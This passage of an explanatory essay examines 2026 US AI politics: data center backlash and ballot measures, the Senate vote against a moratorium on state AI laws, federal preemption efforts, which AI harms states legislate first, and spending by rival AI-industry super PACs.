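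On June 9, 2026, Abbott asked the legislature to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers in its 2027 session, as The Texas Tribune's *Abbott recommends sweeping data center regulation, including eliminating sales tax exemption* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, in the small town of Bullard, he supported banning data centers from rural neighborhoods. On August 3 he ordered regulators and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's power grid, to audit data centers before any project could move forward. By late August he was saying the companies had "dug their own grave."

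The August order stopped less than Abbott's announcement implied. ERCOT said it could refuse connections only to data centers that wanted at least 75 megawatts, enough power for nearly 19,000 homes, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Companies that built their own power plants did not need to connect, and parts of Texas, including El Paso, lie outside ERCOT's grid.

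On September 21 Abbott tried to close these gaps by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. A month later the watchdog group Public Citizen said the agency was still issuing some (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The agency said it was complying, but the finding led the state to shut down an automatic permit system.

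Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate, had called for a halt in July. When Abbott ordered one, she replied that the pause "could be for one day – and no one buys it," according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026). She later called it a pause "in name only." The loopholes gave that charge some support, and so did the schedule, since ERCOT expected to finish the audit in December, a month after the election.

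A late reversal can still help if voters stop seeing a difference between the candidates on the issue. But voters have to believe the reversal, and Abbott's opponent, Hinojosa, could quote his praise from less than a year before. She therefore questioned the sincerity of his pause, which let her promise a real moratorium.

Abbott lost on November 3. He had a public record of courting the industry, and his reversal in the last five months of the campaign was not enough to save him, though he might have lost by more without it. Data centers may not have caused his defeat. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, also turned against data centers and lost the Senate race the same night, when Republicans were losing across the country. In Texas, 57% of voters rated AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, almost the same as the national figure.

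Brendan Steinhauser, who once managed a Republican Senate campaign and now runs a group that favors AI safeguards, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better by acting earlier and more forcefully but, given the margin, would not say that Abbott could have won. Illinois is a loose comparison. Governor JB Pritzker ordered a pause on data center tax credits in June and won that November, but he is a Democrat in a Democratic state and ran in a good year for his party, so his win is weak evidence about the effect of the pause.

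Abbott may also have had good reasons to change his mind. He was responsible for a strained grid, and as few as 28% of data centers had answered a mandatory state survey about their water use, according to The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026). He might have issued the same orders on the same dates simply because he had learned more about the problem.

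### What voters decided directly

A ballot measure lets voters decide a single issue without weighing a candidate's party and record. On November 3 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring limits won 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. Ballotpedia's total of 47 is higher because it covers all of 2026, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

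Lawyers for the industry point out that many of the measures were targeted rather than total bans. Ohio held 21 of the 41, and WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists them. Only three of Ohio's measures banned data centers of any size. Seven banned those above 25 megawatts, and one in Urbana banned those above 7.5. But the largest AI campuses need hundreds of megawatts, so a 25-megawatt cap effectively bans them.

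On the same ballots, Ohio voters recalled officials who had supported data centers. Voters in Piqua removed three city commissioners, each with at least 70% in favor, and voters in Urbana removed Mayor Bill Bean with 73%. A recall is better evidence of punishment than a lost election because voters are not choosing between parties, but residents who organize a recall may have other grievances against the same officials.

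The measures affected the industry's local allies more than the industry itself. Projects with permits will mostly go ahead as planned, and state law often protects them. According to the National Law Review, existing data centers may gain, because they will face less new competition and can charge higher rents.

### Electric bills or fear of AI?

Most of the Ohio measures regulated things that neighbors can see, hear or pay for. Perry's measure sets noise limits and requires developers who want tax incentives to post a bond to back their promises about jobs and tax revenue. Grove City's requires a citywide vote on any development that would cover at least 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Residents told WVXU that they worried about electricity costs, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy.

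These complaints matter more to politicians than fear of AI itself, partly because voters can trace them to local decisions. A resident can see an increase in a monthly electric bill and connect it to a nearby data center, and the data center to a council vote. A resident who fears that AI will escape human control has much less reason to go to the council meeting, because if the council refuses the project, the company can train the same model somewhere else. In TrueDot's poll, more voters named higher electricity bills than harms from AI as their top worry about data centers.

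Still, fear of AI may add to the anger. Technology executives and leading Republicans told Axios that data centers had become a proxy for people's feelings about AI, and that unease could make people less willing to tolerate a noisy one nearby. The Ohio results are weak evidence for this. The measures that limited data centers by name won between 61% and 87%, while Grove City's measure, which dealt with size, power and water but applied to any large project, won only 54.6%. However, Grove City's measure set up a vote instead of a ban, and some of its opponents may have wanted more warehouses or housing.

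A politician who wants to calm voters could back a law that makes developers pay for their own power. That could make data centers acceptable again to voters who object mainly to costs, but not to those who object to AI. About three-quarters of midterm voters opposed a data center in their own community, but exit polls did not include a question about which terms would change their minds.

### Governors paused, legislatures hesitated

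In 2026, governors suspended tax breaks more easily than legislatures repealed them. Ohio's Republican legislature voted in 2025 to end part of the state's tax exemption for data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. When the speaker began counting votes for an override in March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the state's construction unions signed a letter opposing the override, according to WVXU's *Big tech, unions ask Ohio leader to leave data center tax break* (2026).

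After Signal Ohio reported how much the sales tax exemption cost, DeWine paused new applications in late May. On June 10, in the last scheduled session before the election, legislative leaders pulled a bill to shrink future tax breaks before a planned vote. House members had objected to extending the exemption at all, according to WVXU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026).

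The budget gave DeWine a plain reason for the pause, though he may also have wanted to protect his party's candidates. His own reputation is not an obvious reason, because term limits barred him from running again. He was also still defending data centers when he announced the pause, saying that about $37 billion of investment in two years had been worthwhile.

Ohio's pause on new tax exemptions for data centers saves less than it seems to. Amazon, Google and Meta have contracts that keep the exemption for anything they build in the state until at least the mid-2050s. "That cake is baked and half eaten," said Brian Chavez, a Republican state senator. Mint's *States that gave data centres billions in tax breaks* describes states as "ripping up the deals," which is too strong for Ohio, where existing deals remain in place. Governors can claim credit for a pause immediately, and few voters will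 notice that most of the lost revenue is still going to the same companies.

A governor can also sign an order alone, while a repeal needs a majority of members, some of whom have unions or large sites in their districts. Results varied in other states. Georgia's state senate passed a bill to end subsidies for data center equipment, according to Political Bytes (2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, MultiState reports. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers in July. Earlier in the year, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, bypassed the politicians and required their city to get voter approval for such tax incentives.

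Bernie Sanders has argued for a national halt, and after the November results he called for a federal ban on new data centers. The Cato Institute, which favors limited government, replied that a national ban would override the local choice that voters had exercised through the ballot measures. Towns that want the tax revenue would lose it. Any ban would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so for now its supporters can back it without having to answer for its effects on construction jobs or electricity prices.

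### Contracts, bailouts and research grants

Voters can trace a government AI contract to a company, but usually not to a place or a legislator's vote. They still dislike such contracts, at least in some settings. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a Rainey Center survey in which more voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI it tested. In the same survey, 54% wanted technology executives to stay out of politics and 15% did not. The contracts Harbath describes are worth billions of dollars, go to major technology companies and involve sensitive work such as law enforcement and immigration. Voters might object to any one of these features, so the result is a poor guide to their views on a small contract for flood-forecasting software.

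Politicians risk almost nothing by opposing a rescue of the AI industry. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, promised that there would be no federal bailout. A House resolution against an AI bailout lets members put the same promise on record. It would not have the force of law, so a later Congress could still rescue a company whose collapse threatened the banks. But members who had supported the resolution and then voted for the rescue would give their opponents easy material for an attack ad.

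Research grants have drawn little of this anger. The attacks on Husted, Merrin and Abbott and the 41 ballot measures were all about data centers. The National Science Foundation has funded a network of AI research institutes since 2020, typically giving each about $20 million over five years. Expert reviewers judge the proposals, the money goes to universities, and the grants don't raise anyone's electric bill. Members of Congress can announce a grant to a university in their state, so they get some credit with very little risk.

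A politician can make a grant embarrassing by singling it out. From 1975 to 1988 Senator William Proxmire gave a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending, and the first went to an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. The ridicule worked because each project had a name, a price and a silly description. An AI grant could be ridiculed in the same way, though a study of how to stop chatbots from lying would be hard to mock.

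American support for nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, shows how backers can protect research funding from a frightening prediction. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could copy themselves and warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario called "gray goo." The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2000, the year President Clinton launched a national nanotechnology program.

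Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a prominent advocate for federal nanotechnology funding, argued that the molecular machines Eric Drexler had proposed were impossible. In a published exchange in late 2003, Smalley said Drexler and his circle had "scared our children." That December, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin argued in *Bounding an Emerging Technology* (2011) that the dispute was partly about who could speak for the field, which affected its funding and legislation as well as its science.

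The 2003 law called for a study of responsible development that covered self-replicating machines. But members of Congress never had to rule on gray goo themselves, because eminent scientists had already dismissed it as one outsider's fantasy. Backers of AI research cannot dismiss warnings of extinction that way, because those who give them include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and the heads of companies that benefit from public support. They can, however, present some of the spending as protection. British ministers, for example, describe the work of the publicly funded AI Security Institute as a defense against AI's dangers.

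## What kinds of AI rules these incentives produce

A legislator can look like a protector of the public without spending public money. Any member of Congress can introduce an AI bill in the week a frightening story breaks, issue a press release and leave the bill in committee. Mayhew called this position-taking, and it can win credit whether or not policy changes. Writing a bill that can pass is harder, because its sponsors have to decide who must do what, and the affected companies will object.

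The bill may look the same in both cases, so the sponsor's next steps are more informative. A sponsor who wants a law recruits cosponsors from the other party, drops sections that would lose votes and tries to attach the text to a bill that Congress has to pass. Most of this work happens out of voters' sight and earns little credit.

### Many bills and few laws

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of AI bills and passed few, according to NOTUS. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one as enacted by August 3, 2026. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Congress also used the annual defense bill to set rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech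 Policy Roundup*. Few voters follow the details of that bill, so these rules do little for members' reputations.

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The share that became law fell from about 16% to 12%. More legislators may have been writing bills for show, or they may have been writing bills on new subjects, which often need several sessions to pass. Other counts of the 2025 laws range from 131 to 159 because people define AI laws differently.

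### How 99 senators came to vote the same way

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill ran to more than a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

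Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies made the moratorium on state AI laws their top priority, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition to satisfy the rules for budget bills. States would have had to stop regulating AI to get a share of $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

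Opponents of the moratorium on state AI enforcement included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium*. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were especially vocal (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

In the week Blackburn wrote to the majority leader against the moratorium, she privately proposed a shorter one to Cruz that would spare certain state laws, Axios (2025) reported. On Sunday, June 29, the two agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed to stop AI from copying singers' voices. Critics pointed out that states would still have been unable to enforce rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to *Senate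 pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

Less than a day later Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Blackburn said the compromise could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She had long worked on children's online safety and represents Nashville. By 2026 she was running for governor on a platform that included AI protections for children.

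One senator's change of mind could matter this much because Republicans held only 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side wanted to remove the moratorium and only the four outspoken Republicans agreed, the amendment would have passed 51–49. Without Blackburn the count would have been 50–50, and a tie defeats an amendment unless the vice president votes for it. This count is a guess, since other Republicans may have had private doubts. But Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn, and Jim Steyer, a children's advocate who opposed the moratorium, said that until a few hours before the vote it had looked as if the moratorium might survive.

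The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz suggested a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call (Axios, 2025). Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter," as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Because the provision was about to fail anyway, a senator who favored it gained nothing by voting to keep it and would have given a future opponent material for an attack ad. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to remove it. If the guess of 51–49 is right, 48 of those 99 had been willing to accept a moratorium.

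Even the amendment's sponsors did not oppose national rules. Hendrix quotes Blackburn as saying that states should keep their powers "until" Congress passes online safety and privacy laws that override them. Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work on a new federal framework.

Many commentators have nonetheless treated the vote as a consensus. Sanders and Schneier (2026) called Congress "essentially unanimous" in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*. City Journal, which had supported the moratorium, attributed the result to politicians' sense of public fear. That explanation fits Weigel's (2025) report, in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that by November 2025 the moratorium was back on the agenda and Republicans were openly split over it.

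### Preemption after the vote

An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill also failed, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states on the list would lose some of their broadband money. Trump's advisers also had to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules.

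That draft could not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. The first two were among the subjects that angered voters most, so the exemptions look like an attempt to avoid blame. But they also cover matters that American states have traditionally handled, so a lawyer who ignored the polls might have chosen the same ones.

The order had mixed effects. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, down from 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Brennen found no clear link to party control or to the broadband money at stake. Washington applied more direct pressure in Utah, where a safety bill for the largest AI developers, sponsored by Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the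 White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable," and it died there, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Reports differ on whether the Justice Department sued over state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) mentions a department suit over Colorado's 2024 law on biased algorithms. But PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* cites a September Politico report that the department had not brought the challenges it threatened and that state lawmakers had come to see the order as ineffective. Both could be right if the department joined a case by Elon Musk's company xAI rather than starting its own. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

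A House draft from June 2026 would have frozen state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. In July, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would bar states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. After the midterms, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand ("floor preemption"). Obernolte had not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

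Going ahead alone would probably make the bill easier for Democrats to praise but harder to enact. In January Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Trahan, who reportedly wants a leadership post, has a reason to drop a form of preemption that many Democrats detest. She may also have concluded that stricter state rules protect people better, a view held by EPIC, a privacy group that has consistently fought preemption.

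As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that broadly overrides state AI rules. At a Washington event on December 1, a technology lobbyist, EPIC's director and Fiefia all doubted that a comprehensive AI law would come soon, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

### Ways to avoid the decision

Weaver's strategies for avoiding blame all appear in this history, most clearly the strategy of keeping a subject off the agenda. The moratorium would have kept AI bills off state legislatures' agendas for ten years, and its backers put it in a budget bill, where few people would look for it. Cruz asked for a voice vote, which would have let his colleagues decide the matter without putting their positions on record.

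In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of academics to advise on something better. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and keep a way to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue developers that caused severe harm. Technology companies had lobbied against it. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

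Commissions often lead to nothing, but in June 2025 the experts warned of "irreversible harms" and proposed rules on transparency and whistleblowers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The delay spared Newsom a fight with the industry in 2024 and gave him a law he could defend with the experts' report. The failed bill was useful too, because its author, Scott Wiener, used the argument over it to write one that could pass.

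Politicians can also leave a decision to another level of government. In a floor speech on the moratorium, Blackburn said the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and praised the states for acting, IAPP reported. Leaving the subject to the states also left them to take the blame for strict rules or weak ones. In November 2026, by contrast, governors of both parties asked Washington to oversee the most serious national and international dangers, while the states kept their power to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). This is a sensible division, because one state can't do much about a danger that crosses borders. It also means that governors handle harms to people they can meet, while Congress handles dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet.

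Cruz joined the majority at the last moment when he voted against his own proposal. Some Republicans may also have joined the majority in the nearly unanimous 2026 vote for Illinois' safety bill. They are a small minority in that legislature and could not have stopped the bill. Some may have wanted it, while others may have seen no point in being on record against it.

### Which harms get laws first

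If politicians respond to harms that voters can see and trace, they should act first where victims are identifiable, and enacted laws mostly fit that pattern.

| Harm | Who can identify the victims | Main US laws |
|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | The people in the images | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) and many state laws |
| Chatbots that endanger children | Families, some of whom sue | California and New York (2025), 14 more state laws by July 2026 |
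| Biased decisions by algorithms | Rejected applicants, who rarely learn the reason | Colorado (2024, cut back in 2026) |
| Catastrophe caused by advanced models | Nobody so far | California and New York (2025), Illinois (2026) |

Megan Garcia of Florida wrote to Congress against the moratorium. She has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, and a senator can't easily tell her that the harm is speculative. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, Brennen found. The parties disagree mainly about details, with Republican bills more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

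Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and passed 14, a success rate of at most 14%, close to the 12% for all state AI bills in 2025. Chatbots stand out as a subject because so many legislators wanted to write a bill about them. Part of the reason may be that Trump's order had left child safety alone, though Brennen thinks child safety would have attracted attention anyway.

Bias in hiring, lending or insurance is a better test of traceability because it has real victims who are hard to find. An applicant rejected because of a flawed algorithm usually gets the same email as other rejected applicants. Brennen says broad laws against algorithmic discrimination collapsed almost totally in 2026. Colorado's replacement law relies on notices, and EPIC said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." Narrower laws did better. States enacted at least six laws restricting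 the use of AI by health insurers, whose patients at least know when they are refused a treatment.

The laws on catastrophic risk don't fit the pattern, because three states passed them when there had been no victims. Legislators in those states may have believed the warnings. Like the Illinois act, these laws also carry little political risk, and Anthropic, one of the few companies they cover, favors such requirements. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul got the bill changed before it became law, and an industry super PAC targeted the bill's author, Alex Bores. All three states are Democratic. Fiefia's bill in Utah suggests that the president's opposition held back Republican legislators at least as much as the lack of victims did.

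Broad AI laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, were already rare in American states and became rarer in 2026, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Legislators are instead writing separate bills on health care, mental health and employment. A narrow bill gives its sponsor a single harm to talk about and opponents less to attack.

### How AI bills become partisan

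In the early years, AI bills often won votes from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why this happened and what ended it. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

In the survey, 65% of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About three-quarters of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. They also disagreed about police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

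Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a party fight:

- how its supporters define the problem
- how strong a tool they propose
- who speaks for and against it
- which existing policy area they attach it to

Idaho passed a law in 2019 on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its supporters first said such software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was theoretical. The bill narrowly got through committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement that the tools be free of bias and argued for transparency, since nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature passed the new version unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers had helped draft it. Those companies lose business when judges release defendants without bail, so they had their own reason to want rules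 for the software.

Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 to require employers to tell applicants when AI analyzes their interview videos and get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report the race of applicants and hires. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines after insurers and civil rights groups testified on opposite sides. The next year, some Republicans voted for a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and police departments. Six academics supported the bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

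Jacobson and colleagues call some of this early agreement "pseudo-consensus." Republicans may accept a notification rule because it implicitly approves the technology and heads off stricter rules, while Democrats may accept it as a first step. Both sides can take credit for the law, but the disagreement returns when someone proposes a stronger one. The collapse of discrimination laws in 2026 and the parties' dispute over age checks for chatbots are consistent with this.

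Under 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, and none were from California or Texas. Republicans were overrepresented, and people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The study covers only laws that passed before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how often partisanship killed a bill, and it doesn't measure what legislators feared. But a Republican who votes for transparency risks less in a primary than one who votes for a bill about racial bias, which would help explain why the sponsor's change of argument worked in Idaho.

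### Two calls for human control

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, argued that it would make some of today's AI illegal.

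There is a good case that this was position-taking. The sponsors introduced the bill in a Republican Congress, under a president who was calling extinction warnings a hoax, so they could not have expected it to pass. Casar had already told NOTUS that Democrats had a "huge opportunity to be on the side of everyday people" on AI while Republicans sided with industry figures. Supporters also never had to show how a ban would work in practice or what it would cost.

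Sanders is 85 and does not face voters again until 2030, if he runs, so he has less to gain from publicity than almost anyone in the Senate. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, which is the sort of concession someone makes when they want a law. Refusing to concede would not have proved much either, because a person who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has good reason to reject a narrower ban. Private talks with Republicans would be better evidence of an effort to legislate, since they bring no publicity.

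In a speech on November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

Burnham's central demand, that humans stay in control, carries little political risk because few politicians would argue in public that machines should be in charge. It also lets him respond to public alarm while a British law is still pending. But the promise of independent checks goes further than a call for human control. He also chose to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI himself, a job that a prime minister who cared only about avoiding blame would probably have given to someone else.

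## Whether elections reward or punish a stance on AI

Andy Burnham does not have to face British voters until 2029, but American politicians faced theirs in November 2026. In the year before that election, two rival networks of AI donors spent a total of more than $100 million, if one network's own count is right. Candidates had to worry that voters might dislike their stance on AI and that a rich group might attack them for it, quite possibly with ads about something else.

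### How an attack on one candidate could silence others

No group can afford to campaign against every politician who wants to regulate AI. It is cheaper to attack one of them so heavily that the others decide the subject is not worth the trouble. The attacker cares less about who wins that seat than about deterring the other politicians.

Suppose 100 legislators are considering sponsoring an AI safety bill. A group that opposes the bill has $48 million, and attacking one legislator costs $8 million, so it can attack six. If all 100 sponsor the bill and the group picks targets at random, each faces a 6% risk, which would frighten few of them. But if the group threatens to attack whoever sponsors the bill first, the first sponsor is sure to be attacked, so everyone waits for someone else. If nobody sponsors the bill, the group keeps its $48 million and can make the same threat next year.

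Legislators also have to believe the threat, and carrying it out is expensive. Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) explains why rivals might not believe such a threat. A chain with shops in 20 towns threatens a price war against any local rival. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it does better to share the market than to fight. Fighting in the 19th town therefore wouldn't deter the last rival, so the chain does better to share there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. Selten doubted that real firms would behave this way. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that fighting early can be profitable if rivals suspect, even slightly, that the chain would fight whatever it cost. By the same logic, a super PAC that wants to frighten politicians may spend far more on its first target than the seat is worth.

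A threat that deters a politician leaves little trace in spending records. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, modeled interest groups that can give to a candidate or threaten to give to the opponent. A group spends nothing on the threat if the candidate yields, so the money groups spend shows only part of their influence. The model predicts that narrow interest groups will give mostly to candidates who are going to win easily, and Chamon and Kaplan found that pattern in US House elections from 1984 to 1990. The law limits the contributions they studied but does not limit super PAC spending.

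### The crypto industry's example

The cryptocurrency industry tried this with super PACs first. Its committee, Fairshake, put $200 million into the 2024 elections and supported friendly candidates in both parties, according to a CNBC story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. It also made examples of its critics, spending about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Democratic contest for the Senate, while an affiliated committee spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the Senate's banking committee. The ads hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. Porter also lost, and in July 2025 Congress passed the first major federal crypto law, with the votes of many Democrats.

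That sequence is weaker evidence than it seems, though other industries found it persuasive. Porter was already trailing a better-funded Democrat, and Brown was running in a state that Trump won easily. Republicans, who mostly liked crypto, won both chambers of Congress and the White House in the same election, so some crypto law was likely anyway.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, closely following the crypto industry's model. The center favors tighter campaign finance rules, but the first big AI network, Leading the Future, explicitly modeled itself on the crypto super PAC Fairshake when it started in August 2025. The two also share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks the technology industry's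 political money.

### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework for AI. NOTUS's reporters called that phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarized the year's reporting. The network's money comes mainly from two pairs of donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $25 million by the end of March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles filings to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

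The network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the FEC for the whole year. By October 14, 2026, the committee's total had reached $75.98 million, of which it had passed $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Some of the gap may be pledges, or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors, but the larger figure still helps a group that hopes to frighten politicians.

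Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants transparency rules for the most advanced AI developers and limits on chip exports, and it opposes preempting state laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave its main super PAC $1 million, and Transformer lists five other Anthropic employees who together gave about $2.2 million.

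Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it go to elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because it can pay for the nonprofit's policy work and free other donors' money for elections. The nonprofit does not have to name those donors. By the end of September, it had supplied about $23 million of the $29 million raised by the network's two campaign committees. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, written when the nonprofit had supplied at least $5.5 million, called the lack of disclosure ironic for a group that demands transparency from AI companies.

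The next table shows each committee's independent expenditures, or what it spent for or against particular candidates, up to December 1, 2026. The figures come from Transformer's tracker entries *Think Big* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and its entries for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Building the Future.

| Committee | Network | Party of its candidates | Total | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
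| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democrats | $18.79 million | $8.16 million against Alex Bores |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | Republicans | $2.51 million | $2.51 million for Darline Graham |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | Democrats | $18.49 million | $15.03 million for Alex Bores |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First | Republicans | $7.88 million | $1.49 million for Carlos De La Cruz |

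Leading the Future also has a larger Republican committee, American Mission, which is not in the table. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit puts the whole network's spending at $54 million or more, which would leave about $33 million for American Mission and everything else.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, but its two committees reported only $26.4 million. It also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Much of the rest may have paid for ads that discuss an issue without asking for a vote, which nonprofits can run with little disclosure. Outsiders can check the committees' $26.4 million but not the full $63 million. Even $63 million is well below the $166 million that Fairshake spent in the same elections.

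### The campaign against Alex Bores

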